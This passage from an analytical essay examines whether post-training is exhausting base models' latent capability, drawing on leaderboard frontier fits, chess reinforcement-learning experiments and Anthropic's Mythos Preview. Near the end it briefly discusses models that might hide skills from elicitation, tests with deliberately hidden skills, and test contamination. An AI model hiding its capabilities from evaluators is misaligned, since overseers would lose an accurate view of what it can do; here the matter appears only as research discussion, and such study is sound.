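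Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, y₀ + L is the highest, and a and b set where and how steeply it rises. The fitting procedure multiplies each model's distance from the curve by 0.98 if the model is above it and by 0.02 if the model is below it. This pushes the curve up until about 2% of the models lie above it.

To see whether the boundary moved, the study divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering each quarter from July 2024 to March 2025. It fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. If the boundary has not moved, about 98% of the newer models should fall below the old curve.

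| Test | What it covers | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Boundary over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Rose at first |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a competition set | 54% | Kept rising |

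On the four stable tests, the share of newer models scoring below the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. In a group of 500 newer models, that would put between 0 and 20 above the curve, compared with an expected 10. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more of the newer models scored above the old curve than expected, especially in the earliest comparison.

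The quarterly tests cover less than a year, but the additional models extend the record to March 2026. The best of these models mostly fell below the leaderboard's boundary on every benchmark except MATH Level 5. On MATH Level 5, the boundary rose mainly for base models with a lot of pretraining compute, and there was little sign of a general improvement for smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model of how the attainable score depends on size and time:

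$$\text{logit}\,q(x,t) = \alpha + \beta x + \phi(t) + \delta g(t) + \theta x g(t)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, q/(1 − q). x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ is a smooth trend over time, and g is 0 early and 1 late in the data. The last term allows the advantage of size to change between the two periods. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimates are:

| | Earliest date | Latest date |
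| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

The rise from 3% to 94% is a very large change in what a model of a given size can achieve, and it leaves almost no room to measure further gains on the mathematics test. But it reflects much heavier pretraining as well as better post-training. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and Alibaba later trained a Qwen2.5 model of nearly the same size on about 18 trillion, using nearly ten times as much pretraining compute.

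Larger models' advantage also grew over the period. If x uses natural logarithms, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MATH Level 5 by about 1.2 early on and by about 1.7 later. On MMLU-Pro, doubling made no difference at first but multiplied the odds by about 1.4 by the end. Better post-training has not made large base models unnecessary, particularly for tasks that require knowledge.

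### Newer post-training on old base families

We can separate better post-training from better base models by looking at models that appeared after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues divided these into models from base families already on the leaderboard and those from new families. On five of the six tests, neither group rose clearly above the old boundary. On the sixth, MATH Level 5, the models that did rise clearly above it appear to come from the new families.

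Taken at face value, this supports the view that the unused capability of old base models is running out. People kept post-training Llama, Mistral and older Qwen models for another year but improved little on earlier results. Progress in mathematics seems to have needed new base models.

However, the two groups differ in more than their base models. Zhang and colleagues chose many of the additional models by popularity on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. They then added recent official releases from well-known developers, such as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Nemotron models from NVIDIA. A large company is much more likely to use its best post-training recipe on its newest base model than on an old one. The old families may have stayed below the boundary because hardly anyone gave them expensive post-training.

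Better pretraining data may also have helped the new families. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to successive pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, and found that the model gained from them only once pretraining was far enough along. *No Second Run* (2026) describes using post-training results to guide pretraining, because the gains available from post-training may keep growing after the base model's own scores level off. A better pretraining recipe alone can therefore raise the boundary at the same compute.

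### What a stable boundary can hide

A more serious limitation is that the Open LLM Leaderboard runs the four stable tests (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR) without having the model write out any reasoning. The software takes whichever listed answer the model gives the highest probability. Only MATH Level 5 and IFEval require the model to write a response, and those are the two tests on which the boundary moved. Reasoning training mostly helps models that can write out reasoning before answering, so this set-up would miss most of its benefit on the other four tests.

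The missing benefit may be large. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning scored about 60% on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA. The leaderboard's boundary for GPQA is 42% at 10²⁴ operations. The questions and the amount of pretraining differ, but the gap is large enough to doubt that 42% was close to the limit for such models.

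A boundary at the 98th percentile can also fail to show gains from a method that few people use. Suppose 5 of 500 new models use a method that adds 20 points. Even if all five move from below the curve to above it, the share of models below it falls by only 1 percentage point, so the boundary still counts as stable. The check against the best later models would reveal the gain, but only if the sample includes a model that uses the method.

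Gains can also run out on one measure and continue on another. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on recalling single facts and on combining them. Instruction tuning raised the share of facts that models recalled reliably by 76 to 88 points, and further post-training added only a few points. Yet among models with similar recall, accuracy at combining two facts differed by up to 47 points. Post-training can't explain the whole difference, because these models had different bases. But judging by recall alone, there would have seemed to be nothing left to gain.

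On the older version of the leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues found large early gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, but all six tests had saturated by the third of four periods. Extra pretraining compute then brought little or no improvement, except on MMLU. The researchers suspect that the tests were too old or that the questions had been in the models' training data, and neither explanation concerns how much latent capability the base models had.

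A very different estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. For each level on an index of several tests, it tracks which model reaches that level with the least training compute. It concludes that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about 60 a year. If capability boundaries were stable in general, that compute would hardly change.

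The two results measure different things. The essay follows record-setting models, which benefit from better base models, distillation and reasoning training together. Zhang and colleagues estimate the performance level that about 2% of a much larger group of models exceed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the essay's critics and its author also list reasons why 60× may be too high. Later models may be better prepared for the tests, have seen more of the questions, and use more inference compute in place of training. Even a much lower figure would suggest that the best recipes improved faster than a stable boundary implies, although it would not show how much of that improvement came from post-training.

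Evidence from closed models is limited. For those with known pretraining compute, the same kind of curve fits GPQA Diamond scores well. But on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME contest, more pretraining compute brought no visible gain. This could be because post-training differed between models, or because strong models were already close to full marks.

### Training for the test

A boundary can also rise because developers prepare base models for the tests during pretraining. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

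They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the difference between older and newer models shrank to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained the most, often rising from the level of random guessing.

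Further experiments support the explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models produced gaps of about 9 and 22 points, similar to the original ones. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, which scores a model on the probability it assigns to each full answer. They led by 11 or 12 points when the same questions were presented as multiple choice, so they had become better at that format without necessarily knowing more.

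This is some of the best evidence that newer base models have less unused capability, at least relative to one fine-tuning method. Older and newer models trained with equal compute reach the same score after the same fine-tuning, but the newer ones start 7 or 19 points higher, so fine-tuning adds that many fewer points. Developers have moved some of the elicitation into pretraining, so capability that post-training used to bring out now shows up in the base model's score.

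The result covers only models from before reasoning training became common, and it holds pretraining compute fixed, although developers have kept increasing it. Stronger models also wrote much of the mathematics material, so the fine-tuning may have taught older models new skills as well as elicited existing ones. Still, the result shows that the boundary for new base families can rise without any increase in what a base model could reach after suitable training. The adjustment cut the apparent progress per unit of pretraining compute since November 2023 to about a sixth of its size.

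Actual leakage of test questions is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues compared 90 strong models on AIME 2025 and an older mathematics test. Models released after the contest did slightly better on AIME 2025 than their scores on the older test would predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

### Recent recipes on older base models

The most direct way to test whether the unused capability of base models is running out is to apply a newer training recipe to a base model that predates reasoning training. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before o1 came out. A year later, Nous Research fine-tuned it to make Hermes 4. On AIME 2024, Hermes 4 scored 11.4% when it answered without reasoning at length and 81.9% when it did, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%.

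Post-training Hermes 4 used 56 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with the more than 15 trillion that Meta used to pretrain the base. Since the number of parameters is the same, post-training took less than 0.4% as much compute as pretraining. Cogito 405B, another reasoning model from the same base, scored only 40.8%, so the result depended heavily on how the model was post-trained.

However, Teknium and colleagues fine-tuned the model on solutions, some of them written by DeepSeek-R1, so part of the gain may be new skill learned from a stronger model. The 11.4% also comes from the finished Hermes 4 with long reasoning switched off, not from the base model. The difference of about 70 points therefore shows how much Hermes 4 depends on long reasoning, but not how much of its ability was latent in the base model.

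NVIDIA reached a similar level in more steps. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how it compressed Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters, trained it on another 153 billion tokens to recover lost performance, and then trained it to reason. NVIDIA reports that the finished model outperformed DeepSeek-R1. Much of the improvement came from fine-tuning on R1's solutions, but a model that only imitates R1 should not surpass it, and NVIDIA credits reinforcement learning with the further gains.

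The repair stage makes the result harder to interpret. Of the 153 billion tokens, 88 billion were ordinary pretraining data from a newer and probably better collection. Before any reasoning training, the compressed model already scored 80.4% on MATH500, compared with 69.6% for Meta's version. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was almost unchanged. So nearly 11 points of the improvement in mathematics came before the new post-training recipe, and at least some of that gain probably came from better pretraining data.

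These models show that a base model from 2024 could reach the level of early reasoning models with a small amount of additional training. Meta's post-training had not reached that level because the recipe was not yet public. Anyone judging Llama 3.1 in mid-2024 by the methods known then would have underestimated it. These results all come from one very large base model, so they are weak evidence about the smaller and older models that make up most of the leaderboard. A cleaner test would apply reinforcement learning without a teacher to several old base models, with the same training budget for each.

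Similar post-training recipes may draw on the same part of a base model's capability. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen post-training runs on two starting models with 1.5 billion parameters, using up to 1,532 competition problems. Independent runs from the same starting model largely improved the same problems, and groups of runs agreed almost as closely as the noise allowed. The correlation in gains between the two starting models was only 0.25. The starting model's success rate on each problem, even combined with other signals available before training, explained only about 24% to 30% of the predictable differences in gains.

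If each new run improves the same problems as the last, a boundary can level off even though a different kind of method would still produce new gains. DeepSeek made one of the two starting models in Duan's experiment by fine-tuning the other on R1's solutions, and that step was enough to change which problems later training could improve. Heavier post-training can therefore change what is left to bring out as well as use it up, and we can't tell from a count of past gains which effect is larger.

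## Whether larger base models bring new latent capability

A developer who has brought out most of what one base model can do may pretrain a bigger one. The new model will probably perform better before post-training, but depletion depends on whether post-training also has more to bring out of it than it had in the old one.

In an Interconnects essay that compares base models to racing cars, Nathan Lambert expects larger base models to bring new latent capability. Lambert argues that pretraining on the internet leaves a model with more potential than simple post-training can reach, and that a bigger base model can absorb a wider range of changes, so post-training progresses faster. The essay gives no measurements for the claim about size, and its evidence is mostly about elicitation in general. Supervised fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples improved a model's scores, but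 reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts has produced far larger gains, which would be odd if post-training mainly taught new skills. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach, and thinks teaching may eventually become more worthwhile than elicitation.

One reason to think larger base models bring new latent capability is that a better base model writes correct solutions to hard problems more often, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward. If the model's success rate on a problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, about nine times as many groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer.

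The main objection is that developers apply recipes from the previous generation to a new base model before they release it. The gain from a larger base then appears on release day, and there may be no unused capability left. The invented example in the first section included this case, with a new model that came out at 80 instead of 35.

However, a developer who applies an old training recipe to a larger base model on the same budget may release it with more of its capability unused. The compute needed to generate and learn from each token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model five times larger gets a fifth as many practice tokens.

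### A controlled test with chess

Only the big developers can afford to pretrain dozens of large language models and run reinforcement learning on each. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with small models that play chess. They wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, its starting square, its destination square and a flag for special cases such as check), so a game becomes text with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess, using between about 200 million and 52 billion tokens per run.

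Next, they fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles, teaching them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. One of the pretrained models, not a chess engine, generated the continuations, but the correct final moves came from the puzzles' solutions. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on other puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. They removed every pretraining game that passed through a position in the puzzles, to keep the models from memorising answers.

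The reinforcement learning covered 36 pretrained checkpoints of four sizes: 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. This law describes the results:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning. L_pt is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. The first term, f, is the score after a reference amount of reinforcement learning, which Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ operations. The second, g, is the number of points that each further tenfold increase in C_RL adds. The formula is the log-linear law from earlier, except that the level and slope now depend on pretraining.

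Lower pretraining loss strongly predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at small amounts of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at large ones. Scores also rose faster during reinforcement learning when the model had been pretrained on more tokens. The correlation between this slope and the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84. The number of parameters mattered less for the slope, with a coefficient about half as large. In these experiments, longer pretraining sped up later reinforcement learning more than a bigger model did, so it is slightly misleading to attribute the extra gains to "larger base models".

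The log-linear law has no ceiling because most of the runs were too short to reveal one. Only the 20-million-parameter runs came close enough to levelling off for Shen and colleagues to fit a saturating curve. The ten runs' estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and lower pretraining loss went with higher ceilings. This suggests that better pretraining raises the limit of what reinforcement learning can reach and doesn't just speed up learning.

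### Why the gap grows with better pretraining

Better-pretrained models score higher even before reinforcement learning, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that they had more latent capability. Shen and colleagues fitted curves to scores on the same puzzles before and after reinforcement learning, so we can calculate the difference for a few illustrative values of the pretraining loss.

| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning | After 10²⁰ operations of it | Gap |
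| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 5.2 points |
| 0.55 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 7.9 points |
| 0.50 | 10.4% | 24.2% | 13.8 points |

With the same method and budget in every row, reinforcement learning multiplies the score by about 2.3, so a model that starts higher gains more points. This is the best public evidence I know of for the renewal view. However, it comes from fitted curves rather than matched pairs of runs, and the curve for the first column fits the data only moderately well.

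The pattern also can't continue forever. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon approached perfect scores, and their gains from further reinforcement learning shrank. A developer who tested only on those puzzles would conclude that better base models have less latent capability to bring out.

Better pretraining also raised pass@16, while reinforcement learning raised it only for the smallest model. For the larger models, reinforcement learning kept raising pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. If we measure latent capability with 16 attempts and a perfect checker, reinforcement learning used it up and additional pretraining added more, so the depletion and renewal views each describe half of the process.

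### How the best budget shifts

Shen and colleagues also asked how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For each budget, they compared stopping pretraining early, which leaves more compute for reinforcement learning, with stopping late. At small budgets, using nearly all the compute for pretraining worked best, because reinforcement learning did little to improve a weak model. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

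When they also used the law to choose the best model size, the share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. The exact percentages matter little because scores are nearly the same for a range of divisions around the best one, but the upward trend held across that range.

In the chess experiments, the best choice was to put a growing share of compute into post-training, even though better pretraining kept increasing what reinforcement learning could add. This weakens a common argument for depletion, that developers have moved a growing share of their compute into post-training to get the last gains out of pretraining. But the result supports the objection about release day, because a developer who makes the same choice will release each new model with more of its capability already in use.

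### Rare moves and lucky ones

In chess, researchers can measure how likely a model is to choose each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model was already likely to choose, which helps explain why pass@16 didn't improve.

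On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move was the most likely, though a different wrong move also remained likely.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the changes made by reinforcement learning amount to the uniform sharpening used in power sampling. For a 50-million-parameter model, the best single power accounted for only 17% of the change, and the effect of reinforcement learning varied greatly between positions.

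The rare moves were not necessarily new. A move with a 4% chance per attempt turns up at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model solves it only about once in 15,600 attempts, so it will almost always count as unsolved under pass@16.

### What carries over to language models

To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher afterwards on held-out mathematics problems, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. This is encouraging, but all 14 checkpoints were the same size, so the experiment tests the effect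 of longer pretraining and provides no direct evidence about larger models.

The numbers in the chess law won't carry over to frontier models. The largest pretraining runs used to fit it took 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 15,000 times less than the 10²⁴ at which the previous section compared capability boundaries. Even a small increase in model size was hard to predict. When Shen and colleagues fitted the law without the largest model, which has 680 million parameters, and then predicted that model's scores, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.7 or less when they left out any of the smaller sizes.

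Chess also avoids several complications that matter for frontier models. Every puzzle has one correct solution that a program can check, and solving it requires no knowledge of the world. The pretraining games contained no written reasoning, whereas developers of language models now do some of the elicitation during pretraining, which could shrink the gap that grew steadily in chess. It seems likely that better pretraining will still give reinforcement learning more to work with in frontier models, but it is much less certain that the gap will still grow in points.

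### GPT-4.5, a bigger base with modest gains

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4o but had no reasoning training. Many users and reviewers thought the improvement was modest for such an expensive model. Any large gain in capability from the bigger base was not obvious at release.

Lambert saw the same model as a more exciting base for OpenAI to build on. The two reactions are compatible, because a model can have a lot of latent capability and still score unimpressively before further training draws it out. OpenAI could have tested whether GPT-4.5 had more of it by giving the model the same reasoning training as o3 and comparing the gains. It has never announced such a model, and it turned to a smaller one for GPT-5.

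We can therefore infer little about how much latent capability GPT-4.5 had. OpenAI's choice may simply reflect cost, because a bigger model costs more per token to train with reinforcement learning and to serve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest frontier evidence for renewal comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and restricted to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026) places it on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability from the same scores, so models tested on different benchmarks can share a scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 on that scale.

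On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is at about 153 and Mythos Preview is at about 161. To measure how the pace changed, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its record-setting models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it.

| Where the trend breaks | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
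| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The larger ratio depends on very little data. With the break at Opus 4.6, the second line covers only two months and ends at a single new model. If Anthropic had announced that model two months later, the ratio would have been about 2.1. The smaller ratio is less sensitive to the announcement date, but most of the change there also comes from Mythos Preview.

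Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 puts it about 1.0 point above the trend line through earlier Claude models, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was about one month ahead of the trend, which is within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead.

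This comparison is about as close to an experiment as we can get with frontier models. Anthropic released Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 at nearly the same time, and only Mythos Preview was well above the trend. If the cause had been a new post-training method that works on any base model, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. This suggests that the cause was specific to Mythos Preview, perhaps its base model. But Anthropic may have found the method too late to use it in Opus 4.7, or may have decided that the method was too expensive for a general product.

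### How far ahead it really was

Part of the jump may have been Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis from May 2026, compared Mythos Preview with models from every developer. On benchmarks that Epoch AI's public index also uses, Mythos Preview was about one month ahead of the trend (range: one month behind to 3.7 months ahead). Changing the mix of coding benchmarks and making a few additions increased the lead to about two months.

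Scores on the public index show that Mythos Preview largely brought Anthropic level with the field. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists Anthropic's February model at 156, Opus 4.7 at 157 and an OpenAI model from March at 160. Point Estimate puts Mythos Preview at 160 to 161.5 on this scale, which is 4 to 5.5 points above Anthropic's February model but at most 1.5 points above the OpenAI model.

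Some of the scores are also suspicious. OpenAI found that at least 16.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, so a model that hadn't seen the answers should struggle to get much above 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Anthropic argues that memorisation is not the main explanation for its gains on such tests, but this score is hard to explain without it.

In cybersecurity, however, the lead looks real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Point Estimate had put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead, but Epoch AI's estimate is better because Point Estimate wrote before results from newer, harder tests were available, and models were already scoring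 near the maximum on several of the tests it used. Epoch AI's estimate mostly covers writing attacks for known flaws, and the evidence of a leap in finding new flaws is weaker.

### What might explain the jump

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributes the gains it can identify to research by its own staff. It doesn't disclose the details, including whether the advances concerned pretraining, post-training or both. It says the choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty in the index. Few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely.

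Explanations based on size come from people outside Anthropic. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's position on the old line as a sign that Mythos was above the line because of its extra size. Others have pointed to leaked material about a tier of models larger than Opus. Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of this, and *Behold Mythos!* also lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of the later Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

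| Explanation | Who suggests it | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A larger base model | Outsiders, as a guess | Opus 4.7 stayed on the old line, and Mythos Preview costs 4 to 5 times as much per token as GPT-5.5 | Opus 5 reached the Mythos level by July |
| Better pretraining data | Outsiders, as a guess | Would fit the chess results | No public evidence |
| Better post-training | Outsiders, as a guess, though Anthropic's unnamed research advances may include it | Anthropic describes its post-training as substantial | Opus 4.7 showed no similar jump |
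| Choice of benchmarks | Anthropic and Point Estimate | The lead is much smaller on public tests | The lead in cyber tasks is large on many tests |

I think the most likely explanation is a larger base model and some of the undisclosed research. This accounts for the difference between the two April models, and the high price is consistent with a large model. It is still a guess, and the choice of benchmarks probably made the jump look bigger than it was.

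### Whether anything was left at release

The index measures how well the finished model performs, so even if a larger base caused the whole jump, the index wouldn't show how much capability post-training left unused. For that, we need signs that Mythos Preview could do more than its release scores reflect.

According to Epoch AI, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. The two versions probably had the same base. If so, the early one still had a lot of latent capability, even though it was already one of the best models in the world. Anthropic also reports that in external cyber tests the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. Existing recipes had therefore not brought out all of the model's capability by the time of release, at least in cyber tasks.

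Staff at Anthropic had similar expectations, although their views are weak evidence. Of the 18 surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

However, one result shows that a new base model can get credit for capability that was latent in the old one. On a task that involves speeding up a low-level program, Mythos Preview made the program 399 times faster with a standard scaffold, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times, so the older model already had the ability that the standard scores would credit to the new one, though this is only a single task.

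### Models after Mythos Preview

If Mythos Preview was a one-time step, later models should stay at the higher level without another jump. If bigger bases had permanently increased the pace, the distance from the old line should keep growing. Anthropic's later system cards give these readings for 2026:

| Model | Month | Anthropic's index | Compared with the old trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | April | about 161 | 5.8 points above |
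| Opus 4.7 | April | not shown here | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | May | not shown here | On the trend |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | Above |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | Above |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | Above |

In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released its next model as Mythos 5 for trusted partners and as Fable 5, with more safeguards, for everyone else. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, and Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between its score and that of Mythos 5.

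Opus 5 complicates the size explanation. If Opus models are smaller than Mythos models, a smaller model caught up with a larger one within about three months. Anthropic may have transferred skills from the larger model by training on its outputs, drawn more capability from an existing base model, or pretrained a better base model. Only the first possibility would mean that the larger base was necessary.

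By September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above the old line but on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview, with no sign of further acceleration. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each release, so scores from different system cards can't be subtracted from each other. The scores in the table hardly change over five months, and at 13.6 points a year the old line would have made up a 5.8-point lead in that time. Mythos 5.1 is still above the line, which suggests that the recalculated index gives earlier models lower scores.

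Other developers have also kept improving. The best score on Epoch AI's public index has since reached 173, compared with 157 for Opus 4.7, though the index doesn't show how much of the gain came from new base models. Anthropic's record looks more like a single step up followed by ordinary progress than a permanently faster pace. A larger base model could produce that record if it brought a one-time gain in capability, most of it already in use by release day, but so could Anthropic catching up with its rivals once.

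## Capability that standard post-training leaves unused

Standard post-training brings out the skills that developers train for, at the compute budgets they train with. A newly released model may still have unused capability on other kinds of task, or capability that appears only with better tools or far more inference compute. The 2025 online debate mentioned in the first section was about how much unused capability remains and whether it is growing.

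The contributor who started the debate argued that competition leaves capability unused. A company has to choose between studying the model it has and building the next one, and the leading companies mostly build the next one. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what people would later get it to do. Researchers now spend far more effort on the newest models than on GPT-3 or Llama 2, so nobody finds out what else the older ones could do. On this view, people will know much more in three years about what today's models can do.

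The main reply was that the gap has stayed about the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning has brought out much of the capability that was easy to reach. Reinforcement learning should do this reasonably well on the kinds of tasks developers train for, as long as the model gets the same inference budget as in training. RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B left unused most of the capability that 256 attempts had revealed, but this doesn't contradict the reply, because 256 attempts is a much larger inference budget than one.

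The neglect of old models is a weak reason to expect a sudden jump in capability, because unused capability in Llama 2, for example, could cause one only if it took Llama 2 past the best system in use today. One participant suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with the best possible elicitation. The closest example so far is Hermes 4, which was built on an older base model than DeepSeek-R1 and matched its performance. But Hermes 4 learned partly from R1's solutions and might not have matched R1 without them.

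### A bound for messy tasks

The contributor who gave the main reply conceded that models may have a lot of unused capability on messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check. But there is a rough way to limit how much. Assume that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on messy tasks as it already does on the tasks developers train it for. The difference between the two scores is then the most that could be missing:

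$$\text{unused capability on messy tasks} \le S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{messy}}$$

Suppose a model completes 80% of programming tasks that take people four hours and come with automatic tests, but only 45% of four-hour tasks in running a small online shop. The difference, 35 percentage points, is an upper bound on its unused capability at running the shop. The true figure is probably lower, because the model may be worse at running shops than at writing code.

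In a real case of this kind from the debate, AI agents running a simulated business or using a web browser made careless mistakes that one participant saw much less often when programming with similar models. That participant blamed a lack of training and good scaffolds. Others replied that models may be worse at using graphical interfaces. The bound holds under either explanation because it counts the whole difference as unused capability.

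The bound only works if the two sets of tasks are equally hard, and human working time is an imperfect guide to that. It also assumes that the model's score on trained tasks is the best it could do on any task. Another participant objected that current elicitation methods will probably fail on sufficiently advanced models, and may fail gradually. For example, a stronger model might score 85% on the programming tasks when it could reach 95%, and 45% on the shop tasks when it could reach 90%. The bound would then give 40 points of unused capability at shopkeeping, while the true figure would be 45. Nobody would notice the error, because both measured scores would come from the same imperfect methods.

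Elicitation could miss some of a model's abilities even if the model is not hiding them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists several ways this could happen. A model might do best with strategies unlike any in human demonstrations, fine-tuning might need more examples than anyone has, or a model might, while working on a task, pick up skills that further training cannot reproduce.

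The tests with deliberately hidden skills suggest that present methods can bring out such skills, though the tests covered only models of at most 70 billion parameters. The bound is a sensible estimate of what known methods would bring out at a known budget, but an undiscovered method could still produce a large gain.

### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues sort the gains that standard post-training leaves out into three types, based on their source. Inference gains come from more computation when the model answers. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from resources the developer doesn't have, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware.

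Their best example of an inference gain is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has only 4 billion parameters. It performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used recursive self-aggregation, a method in which the model repeatedly combines several of its own answers into better ones. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

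The evidence for asset gains is the weakest. Goemans and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson and colleagues that a specialised dataset can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would. But Davidson and colleagues considered some of their largest estimates implausibly high. A dataset of facts that a model lacks also teaches it something new, so much of an asset gain would not be latent capability, though it could still surprise people who had tested the model without the data.

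Goemans and colleagues illustrate systems gains with examples of what scaffolds have made possible, such as Big Sleep and a complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. These examples don't show how much the scaffolds added. Other researchers have measured this in two sets of results, which seem to disagree at first.

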